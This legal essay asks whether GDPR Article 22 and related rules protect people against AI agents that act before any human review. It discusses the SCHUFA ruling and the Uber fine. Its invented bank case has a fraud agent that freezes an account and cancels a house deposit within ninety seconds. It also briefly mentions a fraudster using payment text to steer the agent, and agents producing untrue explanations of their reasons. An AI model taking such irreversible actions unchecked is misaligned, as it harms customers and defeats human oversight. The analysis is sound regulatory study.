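# Automated-decision law and autonomous AI agents: is review after the fact enough?

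## What does automated-decision law assume, and how do AI agents differ?

Automated-decision law governs decisions about people that computers make with little or no human involvement, such as when a scoring program refuses a loan or a filter drops a job application before a recruiter reads it. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight and explanation for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. In the United States, credit and consumer-report laws require a lender that rejects an applicant to send her an "adverse action" notice. The laws differ considerably, but much of what they provide is after-the-fact review, meaning that once a decision has taken effect,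 the person gets notice and reasons, can contest the outcome, and has it corrected if it was wrong.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out itself through other software. A scoring program gives a bank a score, whereas an agent can move the money. It can take many such steps in a minute, and some of them can't be undone. Whether review after the fact still protects people when agents act depends partly on what the law's drafters, who started work in the 1970s, had in mind.

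### From a French ban to Article 22

Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the rule to a scandal over SAFARI, a French government plan to link everything the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. After a news report exposed the plan, the government drafted a data protection law. The 1976 draft applied only to courts and public administration, which could not base a decision that involved judging human behaviour solely on automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and made it stricter for judges, who could not base a ruling even partly on an automated personality profile.

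All this was aimed at the future. According to Djeffal, the parliamentary report pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States, conceded that human decisions are fallible too, and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law in January 1978. Alongside the ban, it gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. People could also demand that wrong data be corrected. The burden of proof usually fell on whoever kept the file, and the keeper had to pass the correction on to any third party that had received the data.

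Few countries copied the ban. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counts less than a handful of national laws with such a rule before 1995, and names only Spain and Portugal besides France. The change came from the European Commission, which in 1990 proposed a right, with no exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on an automated profile. The Commission argued that people cannot influence the outcome when powerful institutions judge them by their "data shadow". Two years later it added a concern that human decision-makers might give a computer's apparently objective result too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility.

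The legislators then loosened the proposal. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive kept the right for decisions that have legal or significant effects and that evaluate matters such as creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed such decisions in connection with a contract or under a law that authorised them, provided there were safeguards such as a chance for the person to give her point of view. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it does not apply if any one of its conditions is unmet. For instance, the Article does not cover a bank's computer that refuses someone cash because her account is empty, since the computer is not evaluating her character.

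The GDPR, enforceable since May 2018, replaced Article 15 with Article 22. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to cover profiling decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the compromise text kept only "solely". Djeffal describes the rule's history as a move from a flat ban on something hypothetical to a general rule separating lawful from unlawful uses of technology already deployed. Since 1976, every version of the rule has applied to a *decision* about a person, which Bygrave observed is unusual in data protection law, where most rules apply to the processing of data.

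American law developed more narrowly. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, date the difference to the 1970s, when Europe began to apply fair-information principles to all use of personal data, while the United States applied them seriously only to government and credit reporting.

### The refused loan

These rules best fit an ordinary case such as a loan refusal. A lender collects data about an applicant, and a program turns the data into a score. The score produces a decision to refuse her the loan, and the refusal takes effect. The lender notifies her, she contests the refusal, and the lender corrects it if she was right.

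*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the European legal rights that attach to several of these stages. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decision-making, some of it as soon as their data is collected. Where the law permits a solely automated decision, the person may obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, also mentions an explanation of the decision reached. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems.

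Review after the fact works tolerably well for a refused loan, because the refusal leaves the applicant roughly where she was the day before. If a human reviewer finds a mistake, she gets her loan, which makes up for most of what the error took from her, apart from the delay. The rules on contest and correction also benefit from time they don't create, since a letter takes a while to arrive and its consequences take longer.

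### What an agent does instead

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the draft technical standards under it use "agent" as a legal category. The paper identifies agents by what they do: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call on external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each, change things outside themselves, and adjust their plans when they get results. In its finance example, an agent extracts data from invoices, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers the payment. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an agent more loosely in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. The capacity to act is what matters for automated-decision law, and the UK's regulator,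 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accordingly excludes chatbots with no connection to outside tools from its report on agentic AI.

An AI agent runs in a loop. Someone gives a language model a goal in ordinary words and access to a set of tools. The model drafts a plan and issues a tool call, which is a single instruction to other software, such as to make a payment, delete data or send an email. The other software carries out the instruction and returns a result. The model uses that result when it produces the next call, and it may change the plan. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an overseas holiday and an agent that splits up the job, plans the trip and makes the arrangements.

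Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, say that the user has "goal autonomy" and the agent has "solution autonomy", meaning that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to pursue it. The user also can't tell from the program beforehand which steps the agent will take, as she could with conventional software that follows a fixed route. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, report that paths run from a handful of steps to thousands, and that the same agent may take different paths on the same task.

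An agent's freedom is a matter of degree. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from systems that need confirmation for every action to systems that need none. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) likewise grades agents by the complexity of their goals, and the length of the plan can serve as a rough measure of that complexity. A bank can therefore configure an agent to ask before each transfer, but it would lose some speed, which is a large part of why it would want an agent.

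In the refused loan example, the automated process has one effect, late in the sequence, and then people take over. An agent can have effects from its early steps onwards, and each can contribute to the next. By the time anyone writes to the person concerned, the agent may have taken several more actions that depend on the first.

### The bank example

The following case is invented, and the later sections apply their own law to it.

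Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to limit fraud losses. In ninety seconds the agent lowers a customer's credit limit, freezes her current account, cancels the transfer of her house deposit and reports her to a shared fraud register. She loses the house because the deposit doesn't arrive.

All four actions are ordinary, and human staff can take each of them. But it is new for one system to take all four in a row, in less time than an employee would need to open her file.

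### Four assumptions

Next to the refused loan, the bank example brings out four things that the rules take for granted, though no statute lists them.

One assumption is that there is an identifiable decision. The agent may have made one decision, to treat the customer as a fraud risk, with four consequences, or it may have made four decisions. Or the only real decision may have been the bank's, when it set the goal. The count matters because it determines what the bank must notify and what the customer can contest. Bygrave met an early form of the problem in web advertisements that adjusted themselves to each visitor, and asked whether software, even an "intelligent agent", makes a decision when no human is involved. He thought the better answer was yes, because either the program's logic is close enough to human reasoning or the person responsible for programming it is the decision-maker.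 This does not settle where one decision stops and the next begins, which may be the harder question for agents. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. The AEPD's guidance has separate headings for Article 22 and "other automated actions", which suggests that the authority expects some of what agents do to fall outside the Article.

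The rules also assume that someone accountable made the decision. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation expects people to foresee the risks of what they do, control them, and explain any failure. With agents, the knowledge needed to do this is split among the developer of the model, the firms that adapt it and the business that uses it, and none of them has all of it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that as an agent plans, delegates and revises over time, it gets harder to say who controlled a given decision. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD still holds that the processing remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines its purposes. On paper, this looks like the strongest of the four assumptions, because the customer knows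 which bank to complain to. It is less clear whether the bank can usefully explain conduct it neither chose nor foresaw.

That account would need reasons that somebody can recover. Bygrave inferred from the 1995 Directive's right to know the logic of an automated decision that the decision-maker must understand and document that logic. Good logs can show what an agent did, call by call, but may not show why. A language model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation has no necessary connection with the truth. The ICO expects that understanding an agent's actions may take an intensive investigation of logs. Running the case again may not help much either, if the agent can take a different path the second time.

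Finally, correction assumes that someone can reverse a decision's effects. The French remedies of 1978 applied to files (rectify, complete, erase, tell third parties), and they still suit the fraud-register entry fairly well, provided no other lender has acted on it yet. The bank can restore the credit limit in seconds. It can also unfreeze the account, though payments may have bounced in the meantime. An action is irreversible for the person affected when nobody can undo its effects, or nobody can do so in time. The cancelled transfer was irreversible by this test, because the bank can send the deposit again but the house is no longer available.

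### Duties that come before the action

The French law of 1978 also required checks before processing began. Under the Sénat's text, a public body that wanted to start automated processing of personal data generally had to obtain a reasoned opinion from the new data protection commission, and then a formal regulation. The body could override an unfavourable opinion only with the assent of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Private organisations had to file a declaration and wait for the receipt. These checks covered the planned system, but not the individual decisions that might later come out of it.

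Checks on the individual case have nearly as long a history. Bygrave quotes the Commission's 1992 commentary on credit scoring, which would have let a computer approve loans alone but suggested that the lender might delay its final answer on a negative score until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. He read the finished Article 15 similarly. In his reading, the person must be able to give her view before any final decision is made, and the right is not necessarily just a right of appeal.

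The GDPR continues both lines. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe it as an attempt to answer questions about data in advance, with a clear preference for keeping humans in the loop. Djeffal goes further and reads Article 22 as a duty on organisations to design people's rights and interests into automated systems from the start. His reading is far from settled, as the commentators he surveys disagree even on whether the Article is a prohibition, which binds from the outset, or a right that has no effect until somebody invokes it.

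For the bank's customer, a check on the system is very different from a check on the action. The bank might have assessed its agent thoroughly before launch without anyone approving the cancellation of her transfer. The following sections therefore separate what each law requires before an agent acts from what it requires afterwards.

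## When does an agent's action count as a decision under GDPR Article 22?

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Article therefore applies only when there is a decision, no human took a meaningful part in it, and it has such an effect. Otherwise, only the GDPR's general rules on personal data apply.

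Unlike its 1995 predecessor, Article 22 can apply to an agent's decision even if the agent does not profile anyone, because the Article covers automated processing "including profiling". Privacy Laws & Business (2025) gives the example of speeding fines based purely on speed-camera evidence. This reading is open to dispute, because recital 71 still describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone.

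Most official guidance on these conditions predates agents. The EU's national data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in early 2018. The AEPD published guidance specifically on agents in February 2026. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026) called it the current benchmark because no other European authority had published anything of comparable depth. The UK's ICO published its report in January 2026, but it carries less weight because the ICO states that reports in this series are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations. It also concerns British law, and a 2025 Act has relaxed some of the British restrictions on automated decisions, as Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes.

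### A prohibition or a right?

Article 22(1) is disputed: it can be read as a prohibition or as a right that a person must invoke. The wording favours a right, because the Article uses that word and is in the same chapter as the rights of access and erasure, which people exercise by asking. The Working Party read it as a prohibition, pointing out that under recital 71 such decisions "should be allowed" in certain listed cases, which makes little sense unless the law otherwise forbids them. The exception for explicit consent also supports this reading, because if decisions were allowed until a person objected, there would be little need for a rule allowing them when she has agreed.

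The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), agreed with the Working Party in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as the SCHUFA case. It held that Article 22(1) is a "prohibition in principle" that can be breached even if nobody individually invokes it. This is the current law, although the Commission's Digital Omnibus would reword the Article.

For an agent, a right to object and a prohibition differ mostly in timing. A right to object helps only a person who knows about the decision and has time to object, and the customer in the bank example had ninety seconds and no notice. A prohibition binds the bank from the day it configures the agent, so before the agent acts on any account, the bank must either find an exception that covers what the agent will do or arrange for a human to take part. A data protection authority can also enforce the prohibition before anyone complains.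 Article 22 thus already imposes a requirement before the agent acts, but it governs which decisions a bank may automate and doesn't require anyone to review the individual case.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

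The CJEU held that producing the credit score was itself a decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the term broadly, noting that under recital 71 it may include a "measure". According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The score itself therefore significantly affected the loan applicant, OQ, regardless of who sent the refusal.

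Much of the court's reasoning concerned a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring logic to OQ, and the lender could not have explained it because it generally doesn't know how the score is produced. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that in practice the credit agency, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22.

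The ruling is less solid on what counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) found it "less clear" that a score is one, and noted that the judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The judges also dealt with the "solely automated" condition in a single paragraph, reasoning that scoring is profiling, and did not ask what a loan officer might have contributed. It was enough that lenders acted on the score in "almost all cases", but the judgment does not set a minimum for how often they must do so.

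Suppose one agent flags suspicious customers and a second system freezes accounts. If the second system freezes the accounts of nearly every customer the agent flags, the flag is probably a decision under SCHUFA, even though the agent itself freezes nothing. Whoever runs the agent then needs an exception before it produces the flag. This fits the British report's advice, as described in Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, to assess when an agent may make *or contribute to* a decision about someone.

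The test is harder to apply if the second system is an agent built on a language model. The agent might read the flag alongside many other inputs and weight it differently on each run. Finding out whether it draws strongly on the flag would require records of many cases, which the firm that supplies the flag may be unable to access. It's also uncertain how far SCHUFA extends to steps inside a single organisation. The gap that troubled the judges arose because the score and the refusal came from different companies. If a bank runs both systems, the customer faces the same controller whichever step counts as the decision, so a court might see less need to choose the earlier one.

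### Which step is the decision?

In the bank example, the decision could be the bank's goal, the agent's conclusion about the customer, or one or more of the four tool calls. The goal isn't about any particular person, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply to it. The agent's conclusion resembles SCHUFA's score because both are judgments about an individual on which later actions are based. The tool calls resemble the loan refusal because they are what the customer experiences, and each could be a "measure" under recital 71. The AEPD describes calls to tools and online services as "de facto partial outputs" of the agent and notes that users may not see them.

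These readings are compatible. The CJEU treated the score as a decision without denying that the lender's refusal could be one too. A cautious bank would therefore treat both the conclusion and every tool call with serious effects as decisions, and look for an exception that covers each. If the conclusion alone counts as a decision, the prohibition applies before the agent makes any tool calls.

Many agent actions will fall outside Article 22. Freshfields gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent consults calendars, queries other systems and sends messages with no human decision at any step, but moving a meeting rarely has a serious effect on anyone. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds online events and sends employees summaries matched to their declared interests. An agent that emails a file to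 the wrong person may damage confidentiality, but the AEPD also treats this as outside Article 22. It deals with such actions under the general duty to manage risk, and asks organisations to consider from the design stage how to reverse them.

An agent's actions can have a serious combined effect even when no single action does. For example, an agent might cut a customer's overdraft limit a little each week, hold some of her payments for extra checks and route her calls to a slower helpline. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warned that "many small decisions, taken together, can have large effects", and gave the example of automated pricing that leaves certain groups consistently paying more. Article 22, however, refers to "a decision" in the singular, and its test is based on the effects of that decision.

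The best argument for assessing an agent's steps together comes from SCHUFA, where the CJEU rejected a narrow reading of Article 22 partly because it would have made the Article easy to circumvent. If each step were judged separately, a company could avoid the Article by splitting one harsh measure into twenty mild ones. However, SCHUFA concerned a single score, and the court did not combine the effects of several steps. A bank would also struggle to obey a prohibition if it learned only at step thirty that it broke it at step twelve. This second objection seems weaker, because software can keep a running total and stop at a limit. A sensible rule would group steps that follow from the same assessment of the same person, but this would extend SCHUFA, and the CJEU has not adopted it.

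Errors also add up from one step to the next. The AEPD describes an agent that sends a badly written query to a database, receives incomplete data about someone, treats it as complete, draws false inferences and then carries out the wrong tasks. It suggests evaluating partial decisions where errors tend to compound, as well as the final result.

### Does approving the goal or the plan count?

The Working Party considered a decision solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Article 22 does not apply when a human receives a computer's recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding.

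By this standard, approving the agent's goal does not count, because the manager who told the bank's agent to limit fraud losses considered no data about the customer. Writing a general rule, such as freezing every account above a certain risk score, does not count either, because the person who writes it doesn't consider the individual cases it will apply to.

Human approval of an agent's plan is a harder case. Suppose the agent had shown an employee the customer's file and its four proposed actions, then waited for approval. An employee who could read the file, reject the cancellation of the transfer and approve the rest would probably be taking a meaningful part in the decision. But agents revise their plans as results come in. If the agent added the fraud-register report after the employee had approved the other three actions, her approval wouldn't cover it. Her approval would also count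 for little if the plan were too vague to judge, such as "take protective measures".

The AEPD describes effective supervision in more detail than the Working Party did. It says that, besides authority and training, the supervisor needs independence from pressure inside or outside the organisation, and must resist automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests. The supervisor also needs enough time for each decision and the relevant information, including anything the system did not consider. For processes that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests that two people check separately.

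Time is the scarcest of these. In *Double Agents*, a paper for a confederation of European data protection officers, Browne, Capel and colleagues (2026) expect agents to make numerous "micro-decisions" a minute, more than a human can practicably follow. They add that a reviewer may not know when to step in, because she may not know what normal behaviour looks like for an agent that keeps changing its methods. If the bank's agent had sent its four actions to an employee without slowing down, she would have had about twenty-two seconds for each. An agent that waits for an answer removes this time limit, but it is slower.

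A decision remains solely automated even if a person watches the agent make it, unless that person can stop the agent in time and knows enough to tell when they should. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* mentions products that let a person follow an agent as it navigates a browser, or read a running description of what it is doing. The ICO expects that the number of actions agents need to reach a goal could reduce the opportunity for meaningful human intervention.

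The AEPD advises organisations to define in advance where an agent must get human approval, especially before sensitive actions. Its examples include decisions in high-risk fields such as health, unusual behaviour such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's job, and irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Users could add limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a set amount. This is design advice rather than an interpretation of Article 22, so it also covers actions that the Article does not.

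The authority also borrows a rule of thumb from computer security, the "rule of 2". Without human supervision, an agent may do at most two of three things: process unvetted input, access sensitive information and act automatically. The bank's agent could easily break this rule by reading the free-text messages that strangers attach to payments, accessing customers' accounts and freezing them without supervision. A fraudster might then use such a message to make the agent freeze a customer's account.

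### The four actions

The AEPD adopts the Working Party's test for the effects condition. A change in someone's rights under a contract is a legal effect. A decision that leaves a person's legal position unchanged meets the condition only if it at least has the potential to significantly affect her circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact on her, or, in extreme cases, to exclude or discriminate against her. It makes sense to assess the actions in the bank example separately, because the result is not the same for all of them.

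Lowering the credit limit is the action closest to an example in the guidelines. The Working Party's example of a similarly significant effect is a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit because of how other people in her area shop. A large cut would almost certainly qualify, but a trivial one might not unless it is counted together with the other actions.

The frozen account is more straightforward. The customer has a contractual right to use her money, and suspending that right is a legal effect even if the freeze lasts only a day. The practical effect of the freeze depends on what she had to pay that day.

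Cancelling the transfer also interferes with her rights under the contract, and its impact is permanent because she lost the house. It probably wouldn't help the bank to reply that it couldn't have known what the money was for, since the test is whether the decision had the *potential* for serious effects, and a bank can see that a payment is unusually large.

The report to the fraud register is the hardest of the four cases. When the agent files it, the only change for the customer is that another organisation holds a record about her. Whether filing it is a decision depends on how other lenders use the register. If they refuse nearly everyone listed, SCHUFA suggests that filing the report was a decision by the bank. If they treat an entry as a reason to do their own investigation, it may not have been. The bank would therefore have to find out how other lenders treat entries to determine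 its own duties.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Assuming Article 22 covers at least the first three actions, the bank needs one of three exceptions. The decision must be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, be authorised by EU or national law that lays down safeguards, or be based on the customer's explicit consent. Legitimate interest justifies much other data processing, including some to prevent fraud, but it isn't one of these exceptions, so the bank can't always rely on fraud prevention to justify the decision. Privacy Laws & Business stresses this limit.

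The contract exception covers only decisions that are "necessary". According to the Working Party, a decision isn't necessary if the controller has an effective but less intrusive way to reach the same goal. It accepted that volume can justify automation, for example when a company has to sift tens of thousands of applications for one job. A bank that handles millions of payments can make a similar argument for briefly holding a suspicious transfer. But it would struggle to justify cancelling the transfer automatically, because holding the money until an employee has reviewed the case stops the fraud just as well.

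Recital 71 lists fraud monitoring among the things that a law may authorise, but the recital is not itself an authorisation, so the bank has to find a statute and check what it covers. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision on credit scores because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. By the same reasoning, a statute that lets banks monitor payments for fraud may not let an agent cancel them. The CJEU added that automated decisions authorised by statute must also meet the GDPR's general principles and have an ordinary lawful basis.

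Explicit consent looks the least promising. A customer would find it hard to agree explicitly to steps that the bank can't list beforehand, and may not have much choice if the bank makes agreement a condition of having an account.

Two further limits apply even when an exception is available. The first is that a decision may not rest on sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Agents could break this rule by accident. The ICO warns that an agent may infer sensitive facts and use them even if they are unrelated to its purpose. For example, a fraud agent that reads a customer's payments could infer her health or religion from payments to a clinic or church. The second limit concerns children. Recital 71 would exclude them from such decisions altogether, but the Working Party didn't read this as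 an absolute ban because Article 22 itself doesn't repeat it. It recommended that controllers generally not rely on the exceptions for decisions about children.

If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires "suitable measures" to protect the customer, including at least human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the decision. If the bank relies on a statute, the statute must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include the same three. The bank must also tell customers beforehand that it makes such decisions and what the likely consequences are.

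Once an exception applies, most of the protection moves to the period after the decision, though how far it moves is open to argument. A person can contest a decision only after it is made, but she can give her view, and a human can intervene, before it takes effect. Article 22(3) doesn't say when these steps must happen, and the words "suitable" and "at least" leave room to demand more where correction would come too late. Bygrave's reading of the 1995 rule, that the person must be heard before the final decision, supports this.

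A safeguard can come before a decision takes effect without an employee reviewing every case. The bank could have messaged the customer that it would cancel her transfer in two hours unless she responded, and brought in a human only if she did. She could then have explained that the money was for a house. For customers who didn't reply, the decision would still be solely automated. This matters because if a human had to review every case first, no decision would be solely automated, and the exceptions would permit nothing.

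### Whose agent is it?

All these duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. An agent can't be a controller. The ICO rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, though it expects some organisations to try to blame agents for errors. In its view, developers and deployers may lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

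When a business uses an agent, the AEPD determines the roles by asking what they would be if people did the work by hand. The bank is the controller. A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is normally a processor, meaning that it handles the data on the bank's behalf. The provider of a language model that receives customers' data from the agent is normally a processor too. If the agent passes data to an organisation that uses it for its own purposes, such as the fraud register, that organisation is also a controller.

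An agent's supplier may also be a controller. According to Privacy Laws & Business, the CJEU ruled in *Nacionalinis* (2023) that parties who influence how and why data are processed are joint controllers, even if one of them has only a limited role. A vendor that helps decide what the agent is for, what it remembers and which data it may use could therefore be a joint controller. The ICO's *Tech futures* lists the difficulty of assigning these roles along the supply chain first among the new risks from agents.

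Article 22 is harder to apply to agents that belong to consumers. In the ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), William Malcolm, one of the regulator's executive directors, foresees personal agents that pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances. The GDPR doesn't apply to what a private individual does as part of a purely personal or household activity. Suppose a parent tells a personal agent to find a nanny, and the agent searches for the applicants online, concludes that one of them is unreliable and turns her down. An employment agency that did this would need an exception under Article 22, but the parent wouldn't need one if the household exemption applies, which is arguable.

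The rejected applicant might then turn to the company that supplies the agent, because the exemption doesn't protect firms that provide the means for household processing. The company is clearly a controller for anything it does for its own purposes, such as training its models on what the agent reads. It is less clearly a controller for the decision to reject her, since the parent supplied the reason for making one. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guidance, noting only that it may have legal implications. The ICO doubts that members of the public know enough to govern an agent, expects most of them to get one from a provider, and emphasises the supplier's responsibility for good governance before the sale. It says that identifying at least one controller will be essential, but doesn't say who the controller of a consumer's agent is.

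A bystander like the applicant has rights against any controller she can identify. She can ask what data it holds about her and have errors corrected. In many cases she can also object to profiling, and the controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. A controller must inform people that it is using their data even if it has no direct relationship with them. But when people don't know that anyone is using their data, which the ICO calls "invisible processing", they don't exercise their rights. The applicant, for example, will probably receive only a polite message saying that the job has gone to someone else.

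A consumer's agent can also weaken its own user's protection. The AEPD warns that an agent, by mistake or because of an attack, might give consents or enter into contracts on its user's behalf in exchange for something as minor as access to a news service. Contract and explicit consent are two of the three exceptions in Article 22, so an agent that clicks "accept" might appear to allow the company to make automated decisions about its user. A click the user never saw probably doesn't amount to *explicit* consent. The AEPD advises against letting agents give consent automatically without some kind of control.

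## What does the Uber fine show about software that acts before anyone reviews it?

The enforcement case closest to the bank example concerns Uber's drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had suspended or deactivated drivers' accounts without a human reviewing the case first. The software was much simpler than an AI agent, but like the bank's agent, it acted directly on people, who found out afterwards.

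### How the software cut drivers off

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts if ratings stayed low. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

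The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which took their complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch regulator, the AP, took over because the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority where a company is based, and Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) notes that the same complaint had already led to two Dutch fines, one of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

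The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22 and Article 13, which requires a controller to tell people about solely automated decisions when it collects their data. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the deactivation decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human," as translated in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

Taken literally, Verdier's remark sets a stricter rule than Article 22, which has three exceptions. It makes sense if none of the exceptions covered Uber, because the prohibition then works as a requirement of prior approval. The Board's summary doesn't discuss the exceptions, so it leaves open whether fighting fraud can ever make an automatic suspension "necessary" for a contract.

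### Uber's defence

Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. The company says that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. As Sterling reports, it also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation of any kind. The AP disputes the last claim, at least for some drivers with low ratings. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) words the defence differently, writing that Uber *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would concede that it once did.

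Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own count, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The legal maximum depends on turnover, not on the number of drivers affected. Rijo puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, below the ceiling of 4%. A court may still reduce it, as courts often do with large fines against technology companies.

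For AI agents, how the courts treat the temporary suspensions matters more than the size of the fine. Uber reportedly argues that the suspensions were short and that a human reviewed the case before anything permanent happened. Many companies would likewise say that their agents only take provisional steps and that people make the real decision later. The AP did not accept this defence. It treated the temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, and the CNIL explains that a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. Even if a human later reviews the case, the software still made the decision to suspend the driver.

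This seems right, since the effects test does not exempt short measures. If the AP's approach survives the appeal, the bank in the example couldn't defend freezing the account by saying that an employee would have checked it the next morning. A suspension of a few minutes would be a harder case, and the published summaries don't give the usual length of Uber's suspensions.

Review after the fact was also slow. Six years passed between the drivers' complaint and the fine, and the appeal will take more time. A fine this large may well deter other companies, but it doesn't compensate the drivers, including any who couldn't pay their rent in 2021. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

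### A human in name only

Uber could have avoided the prohibition by having an employee review the software's decisions before they took effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered what such an employee must do, in judgments of 4 April 2023 against Uber and a rival, Ola. One judgment concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

Uber said that humans made the decisions in these cases. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports the company's account that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then examined the case under protocols that required them to look at other facts besides the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, on the first round of the litigation, adds that both had to agree. The lower court accepted that this was human involvement.

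The appeal court, however, found that for three of the four drivers Uber had failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible that a human had really been involved.

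Uber's process was fairly good on paper. It required two reviewers to agree and gave them written instructions to look beyond the software. But Uber lacked evidence that the reviewers had made any difference. A company that has its agent wait for an employee to click "approve" would have the same problem, since a log of the clicks proves only that the agent waited. The company would do better to record what the employee saw, what she checked for herself and how often she rejected the agent's proposals. If she had approved all of the last five thousand, a court would probably ask for an explanation.

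The court treated the interview only as evidence of human involvement and didn't hold that a company must always speak to the person first. An interview is good evidence because it can bring out facts that are not in the file. An employee who phoned the bank's customer would quickly have learned about the house, while one who only reread the agent's summary might have approved all four actions in good faith.

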